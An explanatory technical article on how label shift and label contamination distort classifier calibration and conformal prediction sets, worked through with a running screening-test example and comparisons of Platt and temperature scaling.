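# Label shift and label contamination: how each breaks calibrated uncertainty in classifiers, and what each correction assumes

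## Predicted probabilities, prediction sets and the assumption behind them

A classifier is a model that assigns a case to one of a fixed list of classes, such as spam or not spam for an email, or one of several diagnoses for a scan. Most modern classifiers output a probability for every class, adding up to one, and predict the class with the highest probability. People who act on the output often need more than the top class. For example, a doctor may order a biopsy at a 20% chance of cancer but not at 2%. Statisticians have two main ways to make such uncertainty trustworthy. They can adjust the probabilities until they match observed frequencies, or they can replace the single prediction with a set of labels that contains the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Both methods depend on a batch of labelled cases, and label shift and label contamination are two common reasons why that batch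 is misleading.

### Calibrated probabilities

A classifier is calibrated if, among the cases that receive probability p for a class, a share p belong to that class. With two classes, and f(X) standing for the probability of the positive class given the features X, the condition is P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p for every value of p. Calibration is a property of many forecasts taken together, so it can't be judged from a single one. Weather forecasters used the idea long before machine learning. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table from 1920 that groups 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. Of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, 8 were followed by rain, or 53%, so forecasts in that range were a little low.

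Calibration is also a fairly weak property. If 10% of patients have a disease, a model that gives every patient a probability of 10% is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling the sick from the healthy. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, use a constant model like this to distinguish calibration from accuracy. Calibration does let us use the predicted probabilities directly in decisions. If a false alarm is four times as harmful as a miss, we minimize average harm by acting only when the probability exceeds 4/(4+1) = 0.8, but this rule works only if 80% of the patients given a probability of 0.8 have the disease.

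With three or more classes, calibration has several definitions, and papers do not always make clear which one they use. The weakest covers only the top class. When the highest probability is 0.6, the prediction should be right 60% of the time. Classwise calibration applies the two-class condition to each class separately, so that among cases with probability p for class i, a share p belong to class i. The strongest definition requires the whole list of probabilities to match the class frequencies among cases that receive that same list. Suppose 100 cases receive the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for classes A, B and C, and the true counts are 60, 10 and 30. The top class is perfectly calibrated, but the probabilities for B and C are badly wrong. A top-class check would miss that C is three times as common as predicted, which matters if C is a dangerous disease.

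The standard way to show calibration is a reliability curve. An analyst sorts labelled cases not used in training into bins by predicted probability, then plots the observed frequency of positive cases in each bin against the bin's average predicted probability. If the classifier is well calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. An overconfident classifier's probabilities are too extreme, so its points fall below the diagonal on the right (of the cases given 95%, perhaps 80% are positive) and above it on the left. An underconfident classifier shows the opposite pattern. For multiclass problems, the analyst can draw one curve per class.

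Expected calibration error (ECE) compresses the curve into one number, the average gap between stated probability and actual frequency. In its usual binned form, with n cases in all and n_b of them in bin b,

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |observed frequency in b − average predicted probability in b|.

If we take 45% as the typical forecast in the bin just described from the rain table, the gap is about 0.083 and the bin contributes 0.083 × 15/123, or about 0.01.

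Published ECE figures are nearly always binned, and a low binned ECE can hide poor calibration because errors within a bin can cancel. Angelopoulos and colleagues give an extreme example in which a feature x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the label is positive exactly when x lies in the middle half. A model that always outputs 0.5 is calibrated. If its output instead rises slightly with x, by a total of ε, each output corresponds to a single x, where the label is certain, so the exact ECE goes from 0 to 0.5. With two bins split at an output of 0.5, the binned ECE is only ε/4. They also prove that a low binned ECE can be certified from data without any assumption about the distribution, but that no comparable certificate exists for the exact ECE when a model's outputs vary continuously.

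When the curve strays from the diagonal, the usual remedy is to leave the classifier unchanged and learn a correction from a calibration set, which is labelled data held out from training. Binning replaces every probability in a bin with the frequency of positives among the calibration cases in that bin. Isotonic regression fits a more flexible step function that never gives a higher input a lower output. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve. It takes the log-odds z = log(p/(1−p)) of the original probability and returns 1/(1 + e^−(a+bz)), with a and b chosen to fit the calibration labels. Temperature scaling, popular for neural networks, divides the network's raw class scores by a single number before turning them into probabilities, which softens or sharpens all the probabilities but never changes the top class. Methods with one or two parameters need little data but correct only simple distortions.

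*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of these corrections in nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular data and images. It ranked the methods mainly by the Brier score, the squared distance between predicted probabilities and outcomes, which also penalises a correction for blurring distinctions that the classifier had drawn. Smooth corrections did better than binning, which did well on ECE but often made the Brier score worse. For two-class problems with classical tabular models, no correction reliably improved on the uncorrected probabilities, whereas on image models more than 80% of the competing methods did better than the uncorrected probabilities. Binning does, however, have a theoretical guarantee. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that with K bins and n calibration cases, its expected ECE is at most √(K/2n) whatever the distribution, which is about 0.07 for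 10 bins and 1,000 cases. They also show that a one-to-one map such as temperature scaling can have no such guarantee when outputs vary continuously.

### Building a prediction set

A prediction set is a set of labels built to contain the true label with a chosen probability. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, treat prediction sets and calibrated probabilities as complementary. With two classes, a user who keeps getting a set containing both labels learns little, and a probability would be more useful. Calibration guarantees weaken when there are many classes, and a short list of candidate labels becomes attractive.

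The obvious construction is to add labels from the most probable downwards until their probabilities sum to 90%. That works only if the probabilities are right, and Penso, Goldberger and Fetaya (2025), in *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels*, point out that neural networks are typically too optimistic for it. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues set out in a 2005 book, avoids the problem by measuring on labelled data how far down the list one has to go. Its most widely used form, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

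1. Choose a score s(x, y) that is large when label y fits case x badly. A common choice is one minus the predicted probability of y.
2. Take a calibration set of n cases and compute the score of each case at its recorded label.
3. Sort these n scores and set the threshold at the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. Here α is the miss rate that the user will tolerate, and the brackets mean rounding up. If k is larger than n, the threshold is infinite.
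4. For a new case, compute the score of every possible label and keep each label whose score is at or below the threshold.

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, (99+1) × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. If that score is 0.70, a label enters the set when its predicted probability is at least 0.30. A new case with probabilities 0.55, 0.35, 0.07 and 0.03 gets a set of two labels, and one with 0.96 on a single class gets a set of one. A case with 0.25 on each of four classes gets an empty set, which is a valid output of this score. A user who doesn't want empty sets can add the top label, since enlarging a set cannot lower coverage.

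### Why the coverage holds

The guarantee concerns marginal coverage, the share of all cases whose prediction set contains the true label. If a new case has features X and true label Y, and C(X) is its set from step 4, then P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α. In their version of the theorem, Podkopaev and Ramdas also state that coverage is at most 1 − α + 1/(n+1) if no two scores are equal, so the sets are not needlessly large.

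The proof assumes only that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, and so are cases drawn at random from a fixed pool without replacement. Exchangeability implies that the new case's score, computed at its true label, is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100 among itself and the 99 calibration scores (ignoring ties). The prediction set contains the true label exactly when the new score is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration score. This is the same as the new score ranking among the lowest 90 of the 100, which has probability 90/100. The formula for k includes the "+1" because the ranking includes the new case.

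This argument doesn't assume that the classifier is accurate. The prediction sets from a bad classifier still contain the true label 90% of the time, but they are larger. The calibration set does have to be separate from the training data, because a model usually fits its training cases too well. Their scores are therefore too low, and sets built with a threshold from those scores would miss the true label too often.

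The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new cases. The threshold from any one calibration set may cover somewhat more or less than 90% of new cases. With 99 independent calibration draws and continuous scores, long-run coverage varies across calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. A deployed system can therefore cover only 87% of cases even when nothing is wrong with its data.

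### Coverage within each class

Marginal coverage can hide large differences between classes. Suppose 90% of cases are benign and 10% malignant, and the prediction sets contain the true label for 95% of benign cases and 45% of malignant ones. Marginal coverage is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90, which meets the 90% guarantee even though the sets omit the true label for more than half of the malignant cases. The theorem allows this because it guarantees only marginal coverage. A single threshold tends to give higher coverage to classes that the classifier recognises easily, and rare classes are often harder to recognise.

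Label-conditional coverage is the same share computed separately for each true class. Coverage of 90% in every class implies 90% overall, but not vice versa. To obtain label-conditional coverage, one runs the procedure once per class. The threshold for class y is the ⌈(n_y+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest score among the n_y calibration cases with that label. A new case's true class doesn't need to be known, because step 4 tries every label and includes label y if its score is at or below the threshold for y. The ranking argument then applies within each true class.

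Setting a separate threshold for each class requires more data. If the 99 calibration cases split into 59 of class A, 31 of class B and 9 of class C, the thresholds are the 54th smallest score of 59, the 29th of 31 and the 9th of 9, which is the largest score in class C. With one fewer case in C, the threshold would have to be the 9th smallest of eight scores, so it is set to infinity and every prediction set includes label C. Angelopoulos and colleagues say this happens below about 1/α cases per class. Even with nine cases, long-run coverage for class C has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, three times the figure for a single threshold based on all 99 cases.

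Recalibration applies frequencies measured on a calibration set to new cases, and conformal prediction does the same with a threshold. Both methods need the calibration set and the new cases to be alike in their labels as well as their features. Under label shift, classes become more or less common after calibration, so the new cases are no longer exchangeable with the old. Podkopaev and Ramdas give the example of a diagnostic model built in ordinary times and then used during a pandemic. Under label contamination, some recorded labels are wrong, as Penso and colleagues describe for medical images on which physicians disagree. The frequencies and thresholds then fit the recorded labels, rather than the true labels the user wants.

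## What changes and what stays fixed in each problem

Both problems are mismatches between joint distributions. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of meeting a case with features x and class y, and one can split it into factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(y) p(x | y) = p(x) p(y | x).

The joint distribution of features x and classes y can be written as p(y)p(x | y) or as p(x)p(y | x). In the first version, p(y) is the class proportions and p(x | y) is the distribution of features within each class. In the second, p(x) is the distribution of features across all cases, and p(y | x) is the probability of each class given the features, which a classifier tries to estimate. Under label shift, p(y) differs between source and target. Contamination does not change any of the four terms, but it gives some cases the wrong labels.

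### Label shift

With p for the source and q for the target, label shift means that

q(x, y) = q(y) p(x | y).

In label shift, the class proportions change, while the features of each class keep the same distribution. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical pneumonia classifier trained on chest X-rays in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. For months it predicts pneumonia for about 0.1% of patients, but in January it predicts it for 5%. The classifier hasn't changed, so the incoming X-rays must be different. This is label shift if an outbreak has made pneumonia more common without changing how it looks on an X-ray.

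The assumption is most plausible when the class causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms, but it can fail even then. If news of an outbreak brings in people with mild symptoms who would normally have stayed at home, the typical pneumonia patient has milder symptoms than before, so p(x | y) has changed too. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Transfer Learning with Label Noise*, treat this as a separate and harder problem, generalised target shift. Label shift can also arise without any change in the world, because people who build datasets often choose the class proportions. As Lipton and colleagues point out, image classifiers commonly train on equal numbers of each class, which real tasks rarely have. The definition is well settled, and *Conformal Bayes under Label Shift* (2026) still uses it.

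Covariate shift is the opposite assumption, that p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays fixed. A patient with a cough would then be as likely to have pneumonia during an epidemic as at any other time.

### Contamination

Contamination brings in a third variable, the observed label Ỹ:

p(x, y, ỹ) = p(y) p(x | y) p(ỹ | x, y).

The first two factors describe the true population and the last describes the labelling process. The calibration set contains x and ỹ but not y, so treating ỹ as the true class gives the wrong joint distribution.

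Consider all the cases with the observed label j. Some belong to class j and others belong elsewhere. If labelling errors depend only on the true class, the class-i cases in this group look like class-i cases in general, so the group as a whole is a mixture:

P(x | Ỹ = j) = Σ_i P(Y = i | Ỹ = j) p(x | i).

*Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) gives a two-class version of this formula, treating each apparent class as a true class contaminated by the other. The table compares label shift and label contamination.

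| | Label shift: target compared with source | Contamination: observed labels compared with true ones |
|---|---|---|
| Class proportions | Change | Usually change |
| Features given class | Stay the same | Change, to a mixture over true classes |
| Features overall | Usually change | Stay the same |
| Class given features | Changes | Changes |

Contamination can leave the class proportions unchanged if the errors cancel. For example, if half of cases are positive and annotators mislabel 10% of each class, half of the observed labels are still positive.

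Sesia, Wang and Tong (2024), in *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels*, make the distinction shown in the second row of the table. They write that under label shift, the calibration and test data may have different label proportions, but the features for each label have the same distribution in both. Under contamination, the distribution of features for each label generally differs between the two, which is why they consider contamination the more challenging problem. They also distinguish contamination from covariate shift, because the overall distribution of features does not vary under contamination.

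### A running example

Suppose a screening test gives each patient a score of low, mid or high. This score is the only feature and is different from the conformal score used to build prediction sets. Patients with the disease (positives) score low, mid or high with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and patients without it (negatives) do so with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Half of the patients in the source population are positive.

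Only 20% of the labels in a new batch of cases are positive. One explanation is label shift, in which prevalence fell from 50% to 20%. The other is contamination, in which half of the patients are still positive but annotators miss 60% of them, leaving 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of cases with a positive label. We assume for simplicity that annotators never label a negative patient positive and that they miss positives at the same rate at every score. The expected counts in 1,000 cases are as follows.

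| Situation | Observed label | Low | Mid | High | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source, correct labels | Positive | 50 | 150 | 300 | 500 |
| | Negative | 300 | 150 | 50 | 500 |
| Prevalence fell to 20% | Positive | 20 | 60 | 120 | 200 |
| | Negative | 480 | 240 | 80 | 800 |
| Annotators miss 60% of positives | Positive | 20 | 60 | 120 | 200 |
| | Negative | 330 | 240 | 230 | 800 |

The positive rows are the same under both explanations. The negative rows differ because, under contamination, 300 of the 800 apparent negatives are missed positives, and 180 of those have high scores. An analyst can't tell which explanation is right from the share of positive labels alone. The difference matters because a classifier trained on the source data now overstates the risk if prevalence fell, but is still correct if the annotators missed positives.

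Under label shift, the class weights w(y) = q(y)/p(y) fully describe the change from source to target. Here the weights are 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for positives and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for negatives, and multiplying the source counts by them gives exactly the second pair of rows. The weights exist only if the source contains every class found in the target. No pair of class weights turns the source counts into the last pair of rows, because the apparent negatives there have a different mix of scores from the true negatives.

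### The error matrix T and three kinds of contamination

Each entry of the error matrix T, T(i, j) = P(Ỹ = j | Y = i), is the probability that the labelling process gives a case of true class i the observed label j, so each row sums to one. In the example, with positives first, the rows of T are (0.4, 0.6) and (0, 1).

In uniform contamination, the simplest kind, every class has the same error rate ε, and the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other K − 1 classes. T then has 1 − ε on the diagonal and ε/(K − 1) everywhere else, so ε is the only number needed to describe it. Class-dependent contamination allows any T, as in the example, where annotators mislabel only positives. Specifying T then takes K(K − 1) numbers, which is 2 for two classes and 240 for sixteen.

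Under feature-dependent contamination, the chance of an error varies among cases of the same class. One can still average the errors into a matrix T, but T no longer fully describes them. Suppose the annotators in the example miss every positive with a low or mid score and a third of those with a high score. They miss 50 + 150 + 100 = 300 of the 500 positives, or 60%, so T is the same as before. But all 200 observed positives now have high scores, whereas the mixture formula predicts 20 low, 60 mid and 120 high. Any correction that relies on T alone would give wrong results here, with no sign of the error.

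Most theory nevertheless assumes that errors depend only on the true class. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this is an awkward fit, because annotators usually choose a label after looking at the features, while in the model the true class produces the observed label directly. Evidence also suggests that hard cases are mislabelled more often. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) analysed 500 pairs of sentences for which four annotators had judged whether the second sentence follows from the first. The odds of a label differing from the consensus were about nine times higher for ambiguous pairs. Part of this difference arises because the researchers used the annotations themselves to identify ambiguous pairs. Sentence length and word overlap, which they measured independently of the annotations, had almost no effect.

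### From the observed label back to the true one

A user who has only observed labels often needs the probabilities in the other direction. If a case has label j, how likely is each true class? The reverse matrix M holds the answers, with M(j, i) = P(Y = i | Ỹ = j). These are the weights in the mixture formula. Bayes' rule connects M to T:

M(j, i) = p(i) T(i, j) / Σ_k p(k) T(k, j).

The denominator is the share of all cases with observed label j. The formula includes the class proportions p(i), so M changes when they change, even if the annotators behave as before. In the running example, 300 of the 800 apparent negatives are actually positive, so M(negative, positive) = 0.375. If the same annotators labelled a population with 20% positives, they would miss 120 of the 200 positives in every 1,000 cases and produce 920 apparent negatives. M(negative, positive) would then fall to 120/920,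 or 0.13.

T can stay fixed when class frequencies change because it describes how annotators label a case of a given class. This assumes that annotators don't adjust their labeling to those frequencies. Annotators who come to expect few positives may hesitate more before recording one, which would change T.

In another common situation, M stays fixed and T changes. Suppose someone draws 400 apparent positives and 400 apparent negatives from a large archive labelled by the annotators in the example. The apparent negatives still contain 37.5% positives, or 150 cases, because selection depended only on the observed labels. The sample therefore has 550 true positives, 150 of them mislabelled, so its miss rate is 27%, compared with 60% in the archive. The sample also has more high scores than the archive, which breaks the rule that contamination leaves the overall distribution of features unchanged.

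Researchers call the general version of this setting mutual contamination. *Learning from Label Proportions* (2020) interprets its rates as probabilities of the true label given the observed one, as in M. *On the Minimal Supervision for Training Any Binary Classifier* (2018) notes that class-dependent contamination is a special case in which p(x) must stay fixed. Anyone who estimates error rates on one dataset and applies them to another therefore needs to know how the cases in each were selected.

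### Where wrong labels come from, and how common they are

Human annotation is the most familiar source of contamination. Chew and colleagues attribute annotation errors to hard items, lasting differences between annotators, such as expertise, and passing conditions, such as fatigue. The way a dataset is assembled also adds errors. In ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, an image's label often came from the search query that found it, and the labeling relied on crowd workers with minimal training. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had a trained team relabel ImageNet's validation set and found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect.

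That figure depends heavily on who does the relabelling. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared the new labels with an earlier human relabelling of the same 50,000 images. The original label is wrong for 11.1% of images under the new relabelling, after setting aside the 2% with unsure annotations, and for 15.7% under the earlier one. The two agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of images, which implies that only about 6% are mislabelled according to both. Rates also vary widely between datasets. For CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten broad classes, Guo counts a test label as wrong if the most common of about 50 human votes per image went to another class, which is true of 0.8% of test labels.

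Other labels were originally assigned for a different purpose. RVL-CDIP, the standard benchmark for classifying scanned documents, took its 400,000 pages and their labels from an archive of tobacco litigation, where library staff had probably assigned the categories. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, had a team check every label over about two years and found that roughly 10.5% were wrong. The rate ranged from 1.5% for pages labelled as resumes to 31.3% for pages labelled as letters, largely because the boundary between letters and memos is unclear. The original dataset had no category definitions, so the team wrote its own, and different definitions would give different rates.

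These category rates belong to M, since they describe pages with a given label. We can't infer from a 31.3% error rate among pages labelled "letter" how many true letters have some other label. Some of the errors also don't fit the model behind T. For 5.2% of all documents, no category was correct, so T has no row for them. Another 1.5% fitted two or more categories equally well. Only 3.8% of documents had a wrong label when a different one was right, which is the situation that T describes.

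Official records cause a similar problem when they are used as a proxy for what a user wants to predict. For example, arrest records miss crimes that police never discovered. In Lipton and colleagues' pneumonia example, the training labels are physicians' diagnoses, which can be wrong, so a hospital could face contamination and label shift at the same time.

Deliberate randomisation is the only source of label errors that fits the theory exactly. To protect privacy, an organisation may change some sensitive labels at random before releasing the data, and Sesia and colleagues list this among the applications of their method. If a program flips each binary label with probability 0.2, the rows of T are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). The program's designer knows these numbers in advance, and the errors can't depend on the features because the program doesn't use them. With human annotators, both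 T and the claim that errors don't depend on the features need other evidence.

### Cases with no single true label

The definition of contamination assumes that every case has one true class, which is doubtful for many cases. Volkov and colleagues found that 33.3% of ImageNet's validation images have more than one valid label. If a photograph shows a desk with a keyboard and a mouse, the label "mouse" is correct but incomplete.

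The objection is that sometimes even a perfect annotator would have no single answer to record. This differs from ordinary uncertainty about the class. In the running example, half of the patients with a mid score have the disease, but each one either has it or does not, and a perfect annotator would record which. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) makes the same distinction, treating label noise as uncertainty added to whatever the features leave open.

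In *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023) respond by changing the target. They argue that collecting more opinions often would not reduce disagreement among experts. Taking a majority vote, as is usual, hides this disagreement. Suppose that for every case in a dataset, six doctors out of ten choose diagnosis A and four choose B. A prediction set containing only A covers the voted label every time, but only 60% of the doctors' judgments. Stutz and colleagues instead give each calibration case a distribution over labels, such as 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, draw a label at random from it, and run conformal prediction on the drawn labels.

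With one draw per case, the usual guarantee applies to a label drawn in the same way for a new case. Using several draws per case makes the result less dependent on chance but lowers the proven coverage from 1 − α to 1 − 2α. In experiments, coverage stayed close to 1 − α. In a test on skin conditions, where dermatologists had given partial rankings of possible diagnoses, prediction sets calibrated on voted labels for 72% coverage fell about 10% short when judged against the experts' own opinions. Calibrating on randomly drawn labels removed this shortfall. *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2024) builds on a related idea by the same group, in which the prediction is a region of possible distributions that contains the experts' distribution with a chosen probability.

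It is often hard to tell whether a disagreement between annotators is an error or a legitimate difference. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reserves the word "error" for labels given for invalid reasons, such as carelessness or a misunderstood instruction. It cites an analysis of two datasets in which people compared or rated language models' answers. Annotators disagreed on over 30% of the examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements looked like pure error.

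Chew and colleagues propose a test that uses annotators' reviews of one another's labels. If acceptance depends mainly on the item, some items are hard and it is reasonable to assume a single truth. If it depends mainly on who is reviewing whom, the annotators probably have different but consistent interpretations. In their sentence data, the apparent source of errors depended heavily on how truth was defined. When they counted departures from the consensus as errors, error rates varied more between items than between annotators. When they counted only labels that the annotators themselves later rejected, nearly all of the variation was between annotators. The second result is rough because there were only four annotators.

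A distribution of expert judgments cannot reveal a mistake that the experts share. If most dermatologists misread a certain rash, the distribution will give the most weight to the wrong diagnosis, and prediction sets built from it will reliably cover the doctors' opinions but miss the disease. Stutz and colleagues accept that their guarantee concerns expert opinion, since finding out the patient's condition would usually take invasive and expensive tests. Where such a test exists and its result matters, the single true label is still the better target, and the doctors' votes are contaminated measurements of it.

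## How each problem distorts predicted probabilities

Suppose that for each case with features x, a classifier outputs η(x) = P(Y = 1 | x), the true probability of the positive class in the source population. Any gap on its reliability curve then comes from label shift or contamination, not from poor training.

### Label shift multiplies the odds

The odds of a case are its probability of being positive divided by its probability of being negative. By Bayes' rule, the source odds are

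η(x) / (1 − η(x)) = p(1) p(x | 1) / [p(0) p(x | 0)].

In the target, q(1) and q(0) replace p(1) and p(0), while label shift leaves p(x | 1) and p(x | 0) as they were. Dividing the target odds by the source odds cancels the feature terms and gives

target odds = [w(1)/w(0)] × source odds.

The factor r = w(1)/w(0) is the same for every case, so every case's log-odds move by log r. The correct target probability is rη/(rη + 1 − η). With more than two classes, the odds of class i against class j change by a factor of w(i)/w(j).

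In the running example, r = 0.4/1.6 = 0.25. The source odds for low, mid and high scores are 1/6, 1 and 6, and multiplying by r gives target odds of 1/24, 1/4 and 3/2. The table shows these as probabilities, next to what an analyst would see if annotators had instead missed 60% of positives.

| | Low | Mid | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's output, correct at the source | 0.143 | 0.5 | 0.857 |
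| True frequency after prevalence falls | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Frequency of positive labels when annotators miss positives | 0.057 | 0.2 | 0.343 |

After prevalence falls, 50% of patients have low scores, 30% mid and 20% high. The unchanged classifier therefore has an ECE of 0.5 × 0.103 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.257, or about 0.19, compared with zero on the source distribution.

Its reliability curve starts at 0, ends at 1 and lies below the diagonal in between. Nearly certain cases stay nearly certain, and the error is largest for intermediate probabilities. For r below 1, the widest gap is (1 − √r)/(1 + √r), which here is 1/3 and occurs at an output of 2/3. If positives become more common, r exceeds 1 and the curve lies above the diagonal between its endpoints.

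This holds for any classifier that is calibrated on the source distribution, even an imperfect one. If the distribution of features within each class stays the same, so does the distribution of anything computed from them, including the classifier's output. Podkopaev and Ramdas prove the corresponding formula for the class frequencies within bins.

They also demonstrate the effect with simulated data. The two classes follow Gaussian distributions in the plane, centred at (−1, 0) for class 0 and (1, 0) for class 1. The source is split 50/50, and the target is 20% class 0 and 80% class 1. They take the best possible classifier for the source, which they can compute exactly, and look at the target points where it gives class 1 a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. About half of these points would belong to class 1 if the classifier were still calibrated, but a clear majority do. The odds formula,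 with r = 4, corrects outputs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 to 0.73, 0.8 and 0.86.

Real classifiers show the same pattern. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, trained neural networks on 30 medical image tasks and tested them on samples in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Calibration error generally grew with the imbalance. They found that only one of 53 recent papers using the same datasets mentioned recalibration.

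In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) resampled five text datasets to simulate label shift and tested models that return probabilities over a list of options supplied by the user. They concluded that the shift mattered less than the calibration error these models already had, which for one commercial model was 28% on hate speech. But their main measure was the ECE of the top class, which can hide the effect of label shift. In the running example, the classifier calls low-score patients negative with probability 0.857, and 96% of them are. It calls high-score patients positive with the same probability, but only 60% of them are. Overall, 480 + 120 = 600 of the 700 predictions are correct, which is also 0.857, so the errors in the two groups cancel and don't appear in the top-class curve.

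### Contamination squeezes the observed frequencies

Let a be the false-positive rate, the chance that a true negative gets a positive label, and b the chance that a true positive does. In the error matrix these are T(0,1) and T(1,1). If labelling errors depend only on the true class, then

P(Ỹ = 1 | x) = bη(x) + a(1 − η(x)) = a + (b − a)η(x).

This is a straight line in η that stays between a and b. In the running example, a = 0 and b = 0.4, so in a group where every patient has the disease, only 40% have a positive label. The observed frequencies are 0.4 times the true probabilities, as in the last row of the table.

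The classifier is still perfectly calibrated, because the patients haven't changed. But an analyst who checks it against the recorded labels finds an ECE of 0.35 × 0.086 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.35 × 0.514 = 0.30. If the analyst then replaces the classifier's outputs with the frequencies observed in the recorded labels, the measured ECE drops to zero, but the same three gaps become real errors and the ECE against the true labels rises from zero to 0.30. A clinic that treats patients at a probability of 50% or more would then treat nobody, even though 86% of those with high scores are ill.

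When a calibrated classifier is evaluated on contaminated labels, its reliability curve is a straight line from a, the fraction of negative examples labeled positive, to b, the fraction of positive examples labeled positive. If annotators make errors in both directions, the line lies above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right, so the classifier looks overconfident. For example, if 10% of the labels in each class are wrong, examples with a predicted probability of 0.95 are labeled positive 86% of the time, and those with a predicted probability of 0.05 are labeled positive 14% of the time. Recalibrating to these labels makes the classifier underconfident about the true classes.

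When annotators only miss positives, the contamination line lies below the diagonal throughout, much like the label-shift curve after a fall in prevalence. At an output equal to the source prevalence, both give the new share of positive labels, so the mid column of the table shows 0.2 twice. They differ most clearly at the right, where the label-shift curve reaches 1 and the contamination line ends at b.

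Gish, Silovsky and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a New Understanding of the Training of Neural Networks*, derive the same line but conclude, more hopefully, that contamination preserves the ranking of cases as long as b is greater than a, because the line then slopes upward. A model that has learned the contaminated probabilities can still make the right decisions if its user moves the cut-off from 0.5 to (a + b)/2, which is still 0.5 when the two error rates are equal. Anyone who knows a and b can also invert the line to recover η.

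Later, though, the same paper treats contamination as a change in class proportions and concludes that training on contaminated labels shifts a network's log-odds by a constant, which contradicts the paper's own formula. In the running example, the constant would be log 0.25, which gives an output of 0.6 for high scores, but a model that fits the contaminated labels perfectly would output 0.343.

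The straight line also requires errors to be equally common at every score. In the previous section's example of feature-dependent errors, annotators catch positives only at high scores, so the observed frequencies are 0, 0 and 0.571, even though b is still 0.4.

### What Platt scaling and temperature scaling can fit

Platt scaling replaces the log-odds z with c + dz (a and b now stand for labelling rates). The correction for label shift is the special case d = 1 and c = log r, which is −1.39 in the running example. With enough correctly labelled target cases, Platt scaling can learn this correction without anyone calculating the class proportions. If the classifier already needed Platt scaling at the source, label shift changes only the intercept. Labelled target data are often unavailable, so other methods estimate w from unlabelled cases.

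This works only when the input to the logistic curve is the log-odds. *Temporal Probability Calibration* (2020) recommends this input, but some papers, such as *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration* (2024), use the probability itself. A logistic curve applied to the probability can't in general reproduce a constant shift in log-odds.

When researchers applied a heart-disease model that reads electrocardiograms to another hospital dataset, its probabilities were far too high. For aortic stenosis, which 5.1% of patients had, the average probability exceeded the actual rate by 35 percentage points. *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* reports that adding one constant to the log-odds of each of the model's twelve outputs cut the average size of this gap from 25.1 to 1.4 percentage points. Platt scaling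 on local labels did about as well for most outputs, and better where prevalence differed most from the training data. The constant left the slope of the calibration curve unchanged, so it couldn't correct outputs that were also over- or underconfident.

Temperature scaling adjusts only the slope. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) describes it as Platt scaling with the intercept fixed at zero. An output of 0.5 has log-odds of zero, so it stays at 0.5 at every temperature, but the correct value for mid scores after the fall in prevalence is 0.2. In the running example, the usual maximum-likelihood fit depends only on how often the favoured class is correct among low and high scores. That is 600 times out of 700, the same as at the source, so the best temperature is exactly 1 and the fit fails to correct any of the probabilities.

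Godau and colleagues also found temperature scaling insufficient in their 30 tasks, and added an intercept for each class. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) reports better results on image data with the same kind of intercept.

Neither method can represent contamination. A rising Platt curve approaches 0 and 1 at its ends, while the contaminated frequencies approach a and b, so the two can agree everywhere only if the labels are perfect. In the running example, the original log-odds are evenly spaced and would stay evenly spaced under a Platt curve, but the log-odds of the observed frequencies rise by 1.42 from low to mid and by only 0.74 from mid to high.

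This mismatch offers little protection in practice. The best Platt fit to the contaminated labels gives 0.07, 0.17 and 0.36, close enough to the observed frequencies that an analyst could easily accept it. Its ECE against the true labels is still 0.30, because the average output has fallen to 0.2 while half of the patients are ill, and the ECE can't be smaller than the gap between the average output and the actual prevalence. Temperature scaling does less damage because it can't move scores of 0.5. The fitted temperature is about 3, which gives outputs of 0.36, 0.5 and 0.64 and an ECE of 0.15 against the true labels.

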